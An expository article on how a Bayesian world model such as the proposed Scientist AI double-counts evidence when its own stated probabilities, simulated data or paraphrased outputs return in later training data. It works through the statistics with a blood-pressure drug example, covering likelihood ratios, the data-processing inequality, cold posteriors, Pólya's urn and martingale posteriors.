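# Double-counting of evidence when a Bayesian world model learns from its own predictions

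## Background: how a world model comes to read its own predictions

A Bayesian world model computes probabilities about the world from a body of data. Double-counting means updating more than once on the same evidence as if each appearance were independent. A world model can make this mistake with its own output. For example, someone may publish one of its answers, other people quote it, and the quotations end up in the data for a later training run. The later model treats the quotations as observations, although they add no evidence beyond the data that produced the answer.

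Double-counting evidence is a problem older than language models. In distributed estimation, where several stations exchange estimates over a network, a station's observation can come back to it as part of another station's estimate. Engineers call this data incest, and it produces overconfidence. People make a similar mistake. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected the correlation between signals and double-counted information from a common source. The main change with language models is that one source can now be turned into many differently worded reports with almost no effort.

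### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Before seeing the data, a reasoner gives some probability to the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. This probability is the prior. Conditioning it on the data yields the posterior.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose the prior odds that the drug works are 1 to 1, and a trial report is four times as probable if the drug works as if it does not. That factor of four is the report's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and leaves the odds unchanged.

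Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, and the trial report adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A second, independent report of the same strength would add another 1.39. The total of 2.77 corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

A posterior also implies predictions. If 60% of patients improve when the drug works and 30% improve when it does not, a reasoner who is 80% sure the drug works should expect the next patient to improve with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%. Averaging in this way gives a distribution over future observations called the posterior predictive, and samples from it are the model's simulated data.

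The usual test of stated probabilities is calibration, their agreement with how often the claims are true. About 80% of the claims to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% are true. A model that assigns 94% when its information supports only 80% fails this test, because about 80% of those claims are still true.

### When evidence adds up

The step from 80% to 94% depended on the two reports being independent. In general, the likelihood ratio of two reports together is the ratio of the first multiplied by the ratio of the second *given the first*. The second factor equals the second report's own likelihood ratio if the reports are conditionally independent given the truth, meaning that once the truth is known, knowing one report doesn't help predict the other.

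This does not require the reports to be unrelated. Two honestly run trials of a drug that works will tend to agree because the drug works, which is why their agreement is informative. The problem arises when reports agree for some other reason. Suppose the second report is a photocopy of the first. Given the first report, the copy was certain to read as it does whether or not the drug works, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It adds nothing to the log-odds, and the correct probability is still 80%.

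Bara gives an example with more realistic copies. Three analysts predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and a third has interviewed its main suppliers. Three other analysts give different, detailed arguments for the same prediction, but all of them ultimately drew on one credit-rating report. Each panel returns three votes for default, so a reader who sees only the votes cannot tell the panels apart. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call each distinct underlying observation an evidence root, and any number of reports may derive from one root. The first panel has three roots and the second has one.

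Counting roots is still not quite enough, because separate observations can share a source. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, a reasoner doesn't know a source's reliability exactly and estimates it from the source's track record. A source with three correct measurements and no wrong ones has an expected reliability of 4/5, so one measurement from it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two agreeing measurements from that source are both real observations, but the same formula gives them a combined ratio of 10, compared with 16 for two unconnected sources. The ratio is lower because both measurements may be wrong together if the source is worse than its short record suggests.

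### From answer to training data

The problem is acute for Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI agents. The system has no goals of its own and is meant to explain observations and answer questions. Its world model generates causal theories and weights each one by its fit to the data and by a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory's description. A neural network, called the inference machine, approximates the answer that would come from averaging over all the theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which the target is the posterior given a fixed dataset, and labels in the data separate observations from records of who claimed what. The paper calls the system honest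 in the sense that its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. One of its main intended uses is helping scientists, and its answers would be good enough that people would quote them.

Suppose the dataset contains the one trial report on the blood-pressure drug, and training on it gives the system a posterior of 80%. A researcher asks the system about the drug and puts its answer, 80%, in the introduction of a paper, which other authors cite. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because everyone who read the number got a fair summary of one trial.

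Developers then collect the papers into training corpora, which routinely include scientific text. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose training mix contains about six trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), of which 805 billion, or 13.6%, come from academic PDFs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model, whose training data includes papers from arXiv, PubMed, PhilPapers and the S2ORC collection. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that common corpora already include most arXiv papers in full but typically leave out those on other preprint servers. Whether a model's answer returns as training data may therefore depend on where its reader chose to publish.

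The last step is the next training run. Scientist AI has no loop within a single run, because the dataset stays fixed and the designers do not add the system's answers to it. Bengio and colleagues do allow that developers may later add the observed consequences of deployed answers to the dataset for a subsequent run. The enlarged dataset keeps everything in the old one, including the trial report, and now also contains a paper that gives the drug 80% based on that report. Re-ingestion is this return of a model's output, directly or through other people's texts, to the data on which it or its successor trains. A prediction that changes the world, such as Bengio and colleagues' example of an election forecast that influences the result, raises a different problem from one that is only read back, because the later data then describe a world that has changed.

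A model's answer of 80% can be double-counted even if it was right when the model gave it and every later author copied it correctly. Double-counting therefore does not require the "epistemic pollution" described in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), which uses the term for artifacts that look like legitimate scientific contributions but cannot be relied upon, and lists AI training data among the places they contaminate.

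LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, is still building Scientist AI, so the evidence on how much model output reaches the literature comes from ordinary language models. The best current figure is for biomedicine. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched about 1.2 million open-access papers for 379 words that language models use unusually often. They projected each word's 2018–2022 trend forward and attributed any use above it to the models. By this estimate, 89% of papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing, as did 77% of those from all of 2025. Older figures are much lower. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, put the share at more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues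 argue that Gray's method yields only a lower bound, and their own estimate for 2024 is 52%. Their estimates depend on the assumption that, without language models, word use would have continued to follow the 2018–2022 trends.

Assisted writing is very different from re-ingestion, though. A biologist who has a model polish the English of a new measurement has still made a new measurement. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, read the statements of astronomers who disclosed their use of a model, and almost all gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. These word counts don't measure how often a model also supplied a judgment about the world. In biomedical passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those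 from Methods sections. Authors use the Discussion to weigh what their findings mean, so a model's opinion could enter there more easily than in a description of the apparatus.

Authors' disclosures will be little help to whoever has to identify model-written text in the next corpus. Saad and Ting estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 carry a trace of a language model, while only 0.81% disclose any use. The 54% estimate has a wide margin, which depends mostly on how one models unassisted writing. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

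### Four forms of return

A world model's output can come back to it as a stated probability, as simulated data, as someone else's paraphrase, or inside an analysis built on it. The stated probability is the easiest to recognise. In "According to the model, the drug works with probability 0.8", the source is explicit, and a careful reader can set the statement aside as long as later authors keep the words "according to the model".

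Simulated data look much more like evidence. To simulate a whole trial of the drug, a model first draws a theory from its posterior and then draws every patient under that theory. Four times in five, it will draw the theory that the drug works and produce a table in which about 60% of patients improve. With a thousand patients, the table looks close to conclusive, but it rests only on the 80% probability the model started with, and a second simulation might have come out the other way. In the 2025 proposal, the inference machine can learn entirely from examples that the world model generates, because its task is to work out what the theories imply. Information about which theories are true comes from observed data, so it is an error to count simulated patients as real ones.

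Paraphrasing removes the attribution from a model's prediction. "The model gives the drug 80%" becomes "the drug probably lowers blood pressure" in a review, then in a news story, then in a translation of that story. People who build corpora add more retellings. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a pretraining project, used one language model to clean up scientific papers and then two different models to rewrite the results so that expert prose would be easier to learn from. A single paper can therefore exist in two machine-made versions before any training begins. Repetition alone does damage when a model takes text at face value. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an Internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat", where every further copy in an unlabelled corpus makes the error worse and harder to repair.

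An analysis that builds on the model's output is the hardest case, because some of its evidence is new. Suppose a research group takes the published 80% as its prior and runs a small trial with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the group correctly publishes a probability of 89%. Of the 2.08 units of log-odds in that conclusion, 1.39 came from the model and only 0.69 from the group's own patients. A later model that counts the paper in full will count the original trial a second time, but discarding the paper would lose the evidence from the new patients.

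## When a model's output is not new evidence

If a reasoner already has the data behind a model's answer, reading that answer should not change any probability they assign to claims about the world. This follows from Bayes' rule.

### The proof

Let θ be the truth about some question, such as whether the drug works, and let D be the data, here the one trial report. A model computes an output Z = f(D, U), where U is any randomness the model uses, such as a random seed. We assume that U is independent of θ given D.

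A reasoner who holds D and then reads Z applies Bayes' rule with D already in the background:

P(θ | D, Z) = P(θ | D) × P(Z | θ, D) / P(Z | D)

The numerator of the fraction is the probability of this output given the data and the truth about the drug. The denominator is its probability given the data alone. D and U together determine Z, and θ doesn't help predict U once D is known, so the two probabilities are equal. The fraction is therefore 1, so P(θ | D, Z) = P(θ | D).

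In the drug example, the model's answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the photocopied report. Adding randomness to the answer doesn't change this. If the model gives 79%, 80% or 81% with equal probability, an answer of 81% has a probability of one third whether or not the drug works, so the ratio is still 1.

The proof needs two premises: the reasoner holds all of D, and nothing else connected with the truth went into Z.

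### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Information theory expresses the same result quantitatively. The mutual information I(θ; Z) is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about θ. Suppose the trial comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A reader who starts at even odds has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. A positive result raises the reader's probability that the drug works to 80%, and a negative result lowers it to 20%. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trial provides 0.28 bits of information about whether the drug works.

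The conditional mutual information I(θ; Z | D) is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about θ for someone who already knows D. It is zero exactly when θ and Z are independent given D, which is equivalent to P(θ | D, Z) = P(θ | D). A model's output Z meets this condition, so it adds no evidence about θ once D is known. Two trials are instead independent of each other given θ, which is why their evidence adds up.

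It also follows that no processing of D can yield an output with more information about θ than D had. This is the data-processing inequality, I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; D). Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which splits the information in D and Z together in two ways:

I(θ; D, Z) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; Z | D) = I(θ; Z) + I(θ; D | Z)

The term I(θ; Z | D) is zero, so I(θ; Z) equals I(θ; D) minus I(θ; D | Z). The subtracted term is the information about θ lost in processing, and it can't be negative. The model's "80%" loses no information about the drug, because anyone who knows how the model works can infer from it that the trial was positive. A news story that gets the trial's direction wrong one time in ten does lose information. Its verdict on the drug is right 74% of the time, and it carries only 0.17 bits of information about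 the drug.

### Reports that add nothing to those already admitted

Bara turns this into a definition for systems that combine reports. If R is the set of reports a system has already admitted, a further report Z is an "epistemic Sybil extension" when I(θ; Z | R) = 0. The name comes from Sybil attacks on computer networks, in which one participant poses as many. The definition doesn't depend on wording, authorship or style of argument, so a translation, a critique and a verbatim copy can all qualify. It doesn't provide a test that someone could run on the texts, and Bara proves that it is impossible in general to tell from the reports alone whether they share an ancestor.

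Bara's "no-minting" proposition covers any number of reports. If reports Y₁ to Yₘ all derive solely from evidence E, then I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₘ) ≤ I(θ; E). This is the data-processing inequality with the whole collection of reports as the output. A thousand retellings of the drug trial together carry at most 0.28 bits of information about θ. Bara also cites a stronger result from Blackwell (1953), that E is at least as useful as the retellings for any decision.

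The proposition caps the total evidence that retellings can provide, but retellings after the first can still add some. Whether a text is new evidence depends on what evidence its reader already has. Suppose one summary of the trial gives the improvement rate among treated patients, and another gives the rate among untreated patients. A reader can't learn much about the drug from either rate alone. The second summary is new evidence to someone who has read only the first, but neither is new to someone who has read the trial report.

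Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, discusses this problem for human judgment. He imagines a rational person who forms a judgment from some evidence and knows that she has done so. Her judgment can give someone else a good reason to believe the claim, but if she counts both the judgment and the evidence, she seems to be double-counting, since she made the judgment only because of the evidence. Weatherson uses Reichenbach's notion of screening off, and illustrates it with fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that the suspect was there. A detective who already knows that the suspect was there during the crime learns nothing more about guilt from the prints. In the same way, the trial report screens off the model's answer.

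Weatherson argues mainly against the reverse view, that the judgment screens off the evidence, so the person should go by her judgment and set the evidence aside. Discarding the evidence would also be impractical for a world model. If a journal later retracted the trial, a model that had kept only its 80% would have no record of which beliefs to revise.

### The model's own probabilities and simulations

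The simplest case is a model that rereads its own stated probability while it still has the trial report. The proof applies directly to every copy of that probability. A commenter in *Circular belief updating*, a LessWrong discussion, describes what happens when people treat their own predictions as evidence. Someone who expects rain tomorrow takes that expectation as evidence of rain, becomes more confident, and then treats the greater confidence as even stronger evidence.

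Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that simulated data also add nothing for an analyst who has the original sample. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a quantity θ, such as the average fall in blood pressure. The joint likelihood of the real and simulated data is the likelihood of the real data multiplied by the probability of drawing those simulated data from the fitted model. This second factor depends on the real sample but not on θ, so it does not affect which value of θ fits best or how precisely the data determine it.

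The bootstrap is a familiar example. Statisticians resample their own dataset many times to see how much an estimate varies, but drawing a million resampled patients does not make a clinical trial larger. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) derives the same limit for any number of generated samples, and compares generation to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution.

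Dale and colleagues add a Bayesian version, in which the updated probability, averaged over all the observations that a posterior predicts, equals the current one. Counting simulations as data is still unsafe. If the model treated its simulated thousand-patient trial as real, it would end up close to 100% four times in five and close to 0% otherwise. The average would still be 80%, but the near-certainty in each case would come from a random number generator. A reasoner who knows where the table came from stays at 80% whatever the table shows.

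Synthetic data can improve a machine learning model without being new evidence. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* attributes any gain to regularisation, in which the generator smooths a noisy sample. This biases the estimate but can reduce its error. Dale and colleagues give the example of adding rotated copies of images so that a classifier doesn't tie "sky" to the top of the picture. The rotated copies encode something the analyst already believed, which a Bayesian model would express in its prior.

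### Successors and lost data

Suppose a successor model trains on everything its predecessor had, plus some new data, and the predecessor's answer appears among the new texts. The predecessor computed that answer from data the successor already has. The same proof applies if the predecessor's random seed was also unrelated to the new data.

Suppose the new data include a second, independent positive trial, which puts the successor's odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. The predecessor's answer of 80% is no reason to move that estimate up or down. It is lower only because the predecessor lacked the second trial, so it is not a more cautious second opinion.

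An old answer adds no new evidence only if the successor has everything that went into it. The enlarged datasets in Scientist AI meet this condition by design, at least for the recorded data. The condition is harder to meet with ordinary language models, because D has to include whatever shaped the model's weights. Bara warns that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from what it learned in training, so the paraphrase can contain information that the report did not. More generally, according to LessWrong's entry on *screening off*, expert opinion remains informative to someone who knows the arguments if the truth also affects the experts' belief by another route. An answer from another company's model can therefore be new evidence, because that model has learned from data that the successor lacks.

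Often a model's output only partly repeats the data an analyst already has. Dale and colleagues describe a hospital that has its own patient records and asks a multi-hospital repository for synthetic ones. If the repository built these partly from the same hospital's patients, they mix information about other patients with information the hospital already had. An analyst who doesn't know the proportions is liable to report standard errors that are too small.

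At the other extreme, the reader no longer has the original data. Suppose developers remove the trial report from the corpus for copyright reasons, and its only remaining trace is a quotation of the model's answer of 80%. The model would give this answer with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so for the new reader the quotation has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the missing trial. The reader should count it. Any further quotation of the same answer has a ratio of 1, because the reader already has the first.

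The quotation replaces the evidence in the trial, which is different from the model's final probability of 80%. The model started from even odds, so the trial multiplied its odds by 4. A reader who gave the drug odds of 1 to 4 beforehand should also multiply by 4, which gives 50%. Adopting the 80% would mean adopting the model's prior as well as its data. More generally, Dale and colleagues prove that someone who has only synthetic data gains at most the information in the original sample, and they point out that recovering it usually requires knowing how the generator used that sample. This is also why synthetic data can help protect privacy. A census bureau can give researchers artificial records in place of confidential ones, and the researchers still learn something because they never had the originals.

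A reader may also be unable to tell whether evidence is new. In *Circular belief updating*, one commenter imagines a man who remembers basing a belief on evidence but has forgotten what the evidence was. He then finds a supporting argument that may be the one he forgot. The commenter suggests that he judge how likely this is from how he came across the argument. An argument he could have heard any day is probably the old one, while the result of an experiment with brand-new equipment probably isn't.

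In the drug example, suppose a model has a quotation of the 80% but no longer has the trial behind it, and then finds a report of a positive trial. The odds that the drug works should be 4 to 1 if this is the same trial and 16 to 1 if it is a different one. Suppose the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The probability of seeing both texts is then 0.72 if the drug works (the average of 0.8 and 0.64) and 0.12 if it doesn't (the average of 0.2 and 0.04). The correct odds are therefore 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

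### Old and new evidence in one text

When a human author adds an observation, the output no longer depends on D alone. The research group that took the model's 80% as its prior and ran its own small trial published 89%, which depends on both D and the group's new patients, S. By the same splitting rule, the information in D and S together is I(θ; D) + I(θ; S | D), and only the second term is new to a reader who has D.

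For that reader, the group's paper has a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the small trial, and the reader ends up at the paper's figure of 89%. A reader who also knows of the second positive trial starts at 16 to 1 and should move to 32 to 1, or 97%. A reader with none of these data should count the whole paper, with a ratio of 8.

Li and colleagues call a training loop "information-open" if an outside signal S satisfies I(θ; S | D) > 0, and "information-closed" if the model only recycles its own outputs. In their account, the signal can enter through selection alone. Suppose a chemist asks a model for ten candidate compounds, tests them all and publishes the model's description of the one that worked. The model may have written every word of the description, but the choice of compound depended on the test results. The same applies if scientists quote a model's answer more often when their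 own unpublished measurements agree with it, because the number of quotations then reflects those measurements.

Li and colleagues include judge models that developers freeze during training among their examples of outside signals. Freezing a judge keeps it from drifting along with the model, but by their formula this is not enough to make it informative. If the model's data D already include the judge's training data, then I(θ; S | D) = 0, meaning the judge's signal S adds no information about θ. Strictly speaking, the same is true of a proof checker, which only computes what the proof already implies, but a checker still helps real models because their computation is limited.

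### The output as an observed fact

A natural objection is that a Bayesian should condition on every observation, and a record of the model's 80% answer is a true observation.

This is right and consistent with the proof, which gives the result of that conditioning. Scientist AI would store the answer as a communication act, its label for a record of who claimed what. Conditioning on the record can change many probabilities about the model, since it may show which version was running, how it rounds its answers, or that its neural network approximates the posterior badly. But it changes the probability that the drug works only for someone who lacks the trial report.

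A reasoner that labels the record correctly must still explain it correctly. A world model could store "a paper gives the drug 80%" as a communication act and still assume that the paper's author had examined other patients. It would then assign the paper a likelihood ratio of 4. The formalism of Bengio and colleagues allows the right explanation because its causal theories include the system's released predictions as variables. A prediction cannot cause records in the dataset that produced it, but it can cause records in a later dataset. A theory in which the old prediction led to the quotation can therefore explain the record without a second trial. Whether a trained network would find that theory is an empirical question.

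Another approach is to stop a system from drawing any conclusions about the past from its own outputs. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues (2021) studied models that both predict sequences and act. When such a model chooses an action and then conditions on it as an observation, it can mistake its own action for evidence about the task. Their remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, something set from outside. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the posterior after an *observed* action a contains the factor P(a | θ), and that treating the action as an intervention removes this factor. Bengio and colleagues apply a similar rule to released predictions, which may change the system's beliefs about later events but not about earlier ones. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies the two methods as mechanically the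 same.

For a model that still has the trial report, both treatments leave the drug at 80%, because the factor they disagree about is the same for every θ. They give different results when the data are gone, because treating the surviving quotation as an intervention would discard the only remaining evidence from the trial. The rule also applies only to outputs that the system recognises as its own. A paraphrase in a journal enters a later dataset as an ordinary communication act by a human author, and the successor has to infer where the claim came from.

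## How the posterior moves when the output is counted anyway

A reasoner that treats its own stated probability as an independent report moves further in the direction it already leaned. If it instead treats its own simulated data as observations, its estimate stays the same on average, but it becomes increasingly certain of a value picked by chance.

### A stated probability returns as testimony

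In the drug example, the successor already has the trial that put the first model at 4 to 1, or 80%. If a paper quotes that 80% and the successor counts the paper as a second trial of the same strength, its odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. A second quotation takes them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Each quotation adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and there is no upper limit. Ten quotations bring the odds to more than four million to 1.

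This rise in the odds is deterministic, so it happens even if the trial was a false positive and the drug is useless. The inflated odds also reduce the effect of later evidence on the model's probability. An independent negative trial with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should cancel the positive one and return the model to 50%. A model at 64 to 1 only falls to 16 to 1, so after one success and one failure it still assigns a 94% probability that the drug works.

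The growth is faster if each successor publishes its own answer and the next one counts that answer too. The first successor publishes 94%, which the second treats as a report with a ratio of 16. The second has odds of 16 to 1 from the trial and the older quotation, so it reaches 256 to 1, and the third reaches 65,536 to 1. The log-odds double with each model. Real language models may react less strongly. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, two small models with ordinary fine-tuning shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average after eight relayed reports, each quoting the model's own previous score.

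### An uneven prior is counted again too

When the prior odds are even, the odds the model outputs equal the trial's likelihood ratio. Otherwise they differ, and the successor's posterior depends on which of the two it counts.

Suppose the model gave the drug a 10% chance before the trial, because most candidate drugs fail. The trial raises its odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is 31%, and the model publishes that figure. A successor that assumes the model started from even odds will treat 31% as evidence *against* the drug, with a likelihood ratio of 4/9. It multiplies its own odds of 4 to 9 by 4/9 and falls to 16.5%. After a second quotation it falls to 8%, which is lower than before the trial. The successor has now counted both the trial and the prior three times, and the prior's 9 to 1 odds against the drug outweigh the trial's factor of 4 in its favor.

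A successor that knew the model's prior could divide it out and recover the trial's ratio of 4. If it then counted that ratio again for each quotation, its posterior would rise to 64% and then 88%. It would still be double-counting the trial, but not the prior.

Statisticians who work on Bayesian neural networks know both operations. They sometimes sharpen a posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature" below 1, which produces a *cold* posterior. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) describes this as overcounting the data by a factor of 1/T while raising the prior to the same power. At T = 1/2, the data and the prior both count twice. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) distinguishes a cold posterior from a *tempered* one, which raises only the likelihood to that power. The successor that fell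 to 16.5% computed a cold posterior, and the one that rose to 64% computed a tempered one.

With more than two theories, sharpening favours whichever is already most probable. If three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, counting the whole posterior twice gives 78%, 20% and 2%. As T goes to zero, all the probability moves to the most probable theory.

Networks that use cold posteriors, which overcount the evidence, often predict better than networks that use the exact posterior, so overcounting is not always harmful. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* takes this as a sign that there is a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the way the network approximates the posterior. Overcounting can then compensate for a model that gives its data too little weight. It does not help a world model whose posterior was already right, and even for a flawed model,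 the number of times people quote an answer is unrelated to the size of the correction needed.

### Simulated patients return as observations

Now suppose the model has to estimate the proportion of patients who improve on the drug. Its prior makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The model then observes eight patients, six of whom improve. The posterior for the rate is a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. With this prior, its two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, which makes it Beta(7, 3). The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.138, so the estimate is still rough.

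The mean is also the probability that the next patient improves. Suppose the model draws a simulated patient with this probability, and the result enters its data as if the patient were real. An improvement changes the posterior to Beta(8, 3), with a mean of 0.727. A failure changes it to Beta(7, 4), with a mean of 0.636. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.636 = 0.70.

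The simulated patient has moved the estimate, but the expected movement is zero. The model then draws the next patient from its new posterior, and the expected movement is zero again. The estimates therefore form a *martingale*, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

After 90 simulated patients, the two parameters add up to 100. If K of the 90 improved, the posterior mean is (7 + K)/100. K is 63 on average, so the expected mean is still 0.70.

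The standard deviation does not stay where it was. The model now has a posterior based on what look like 98 patients, and its expected variance is only a tenth of the original. This follows from the law of total variance. For an unknown rate θ and further data Y, the law states that

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | Y)] + Var(E[θ | Y]).

By the law of total variance, the variance before seeing Y equals the average variance after seeing it plus the variance of the updated mean. The law applies to the model's simulated patients because they are drawn from its posterior predictive, the same distribution the model assigns to real patients.

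The left-hand side is the variance of Beta(7, 3), which is 0.0191. The variance of the updated mean depends on the variance of K, which has two sources. K would vary even if the rate were known, because patients differ, and this contributes 17.2 on average over the posterior. Uncertainty about the rate adds 90² × 0.0191, or 154.6. The total is 171.8, and dividing it by 100² gives 0.0172 for the variance of the updated mean. The expected posterior variance is the remaining 0.0019, which is 10/100 of the starting variance and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.044.

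In general, m simulated patients reduce the expected variance to 10/(10 + m) of its original value. Ten are enough to halve it.

Ninety real patients would have reduced the expected variance by the same amount, so you can't tell from the size of the reduction whether the patients were real. Real patients would move the estimate towards the true rate, whereas simulated patients move it away from 0.70 in a random direction, with a standard deviation of 0.131 between runs. One run might end at 0.83 with a stated standard deviation of 0.037, and another at 0.57 with 0.049. Both runs start from the same eight patients, but each posterior gives almost no probability to the other's estimate.

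A model in this state also learns slowly from real data. Suppose its estimate has reached 0.83 and 57 of the next 100 real patients improve. The estimate falls to 0.70. Without the simulated patients, the same 100 observations would have brought it to 0.58.

### Pólya's urn

Drawing balls from an urn can follow the same process. The urn starts with seven red balls for patients who improve and three black balls for those who don't. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls is the model's current estimate, and each added ball is a simulated patient that the model has counted as real.

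This is Pólya's urn. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the original version began with one red ball and one black ball. These correspond to the uniform prior in the drug example, and the eight real patients correspond to six more red balls and two more black ones.

The survey gives a theorem that the share of red balls converges to a random limit. If two people start identical urns and draw forever, the share will settle in both urns, but at different values. Early draws matter most. The first draw from an urn of ten balls moves the share of red by 0.027 or 0.064, depending on the colour, while the ninetieth moves it by less than 0.01. An accidental early run of black balls has a permanent effect on the urn because it makes further black balls more likely.

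Someone who watches only one urn sees the proportion fluctuate at first and then converge, as a series of measurements does when it approaches a true value, even though the urn's limit was not fixed when the drawing began.

### Certainty at a random draw from the posterior

If an urn starts with seven red balls and three black ones, the limiting fraction of red balls has exactly a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which is also the posterior from the eight real patients. So if the model updates on its own simulated patients forever, its posterior narrows to a single rate, and that rate is a random draw from the posterior it had at the start.

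This also holds for many models other than urns. Doob proved in 1949 that if a parameter is drawn from a prior and observations are generated from that parameter, the posterior mean converges to the parameter with probability one. The theorem has some technical conditions, including that different parameter values must predict different data. In *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021), Fong, Holmes and Walker apply the theorem to a model that generates the observations itself, starting from its current posterior. In this procedure, which they call *predictive resampling*, the model draws an observation from its predictive distribution, updates on it, and repeats.

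One example starts with ten observations from a normal distribution whose true mean is 2. The posterior for the mean is centred on 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The model then simulates 1,000 further observations from its own predictions, updating after each, and the whole run is repeated many times. By the end of each run, the posterior standard deviation has fallen to 0.03, and the estimate has levelled off at a value that differs from run to run. The distribution of these final values across runs matches the original posterior almost exactly.

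The result for competing theories is similar. Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2024) note in *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* that when each new observation comes from the posterior predictive, every run eventually settles on one model, and the share of runs that settle on each model matches its initial weight.

If a model assigns an 80% probability to the drug working and keeps counting quotations of its own answer as new testimony, that probability always converges to 100%. If it keeps counting its own simulated patients instead, the probability has a one-in-five chance of converging to 0%.

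### When self-feeding is a legitimate method

Predictive resampling is a respectable statistical method, even though every run treats simulated observations as real. Fong and colleagues use it to measure uncertainty. In their view, a statistician is unsure about a quantity because most of the population is missing from the sample. Anyone with data on the whole population could compute the quantity directly. They therefore simulate the missing data, compute the quantity, discard the simulated data and start again from the real sample. The spread of the results measures how much the quantity could vary with the missing data.

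In the drug example, a thousand endless runs would give rates with a mean of about 0.70 and a standard deviation of about 0.138, the same as before the model simulated anything. The error comes from running the procedure once and adding the simulated patients to the data. The posterior then reflects only the small uncertainty left within that run, rather than the real uncertainty, which is the spread between runs.

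Statisticians often use the method to simulate people who really are missing from a dataset. In *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Analysis*, Fong and Lehmann (2022) consider studies in which some patients leave early, so researchers know only that they survived beyond a certain date. The method fills in a survival time for each of these patients, then simulates the rest of the population, and repeats both steps many times. Fong and Lehmann connect this to multiple imputation, an established technique in which statisticians fill the gaps in a dataset several times. Someone who filled the gaps only once and then treated the guesses as observed data would make the same mistake as the self-feeding model.

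The method also works without a prior. Fong and colleagues allow any rule for predicting the next observation, as long as the predictions converge and their expected limit equals the current prediction. They include the second condition because resampling should add no new information or bias. They call the distribution of the limit over many runs a *martingale posterior*. With ordinary Bayesian predictions, it equals the usual posterior.

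Language models may fail this condition. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a drug company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial of a headache medicine. The company has a language model simulate the other 50 many times to decide whether the trial is worth finishing. This is a proper use of simulation only if the simulated patients leave the model's predictions unchanged on average. When a model shifts its average prediction just by querying itself, Falck and colleagues call the shift an "introspective hallucination".

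Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple sequences with a known answer. In one test, each model saw 50 outcomes like coin flips and then continued the sequence. Over 25 further outcomes, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 outcomes, more of them drifted outside it. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even on shorter continuations. Falck and colleagues explain that length matters because a small chance of error at each step accumulates. If a model departs from correct updating on 1% of its draws, there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once in 100.

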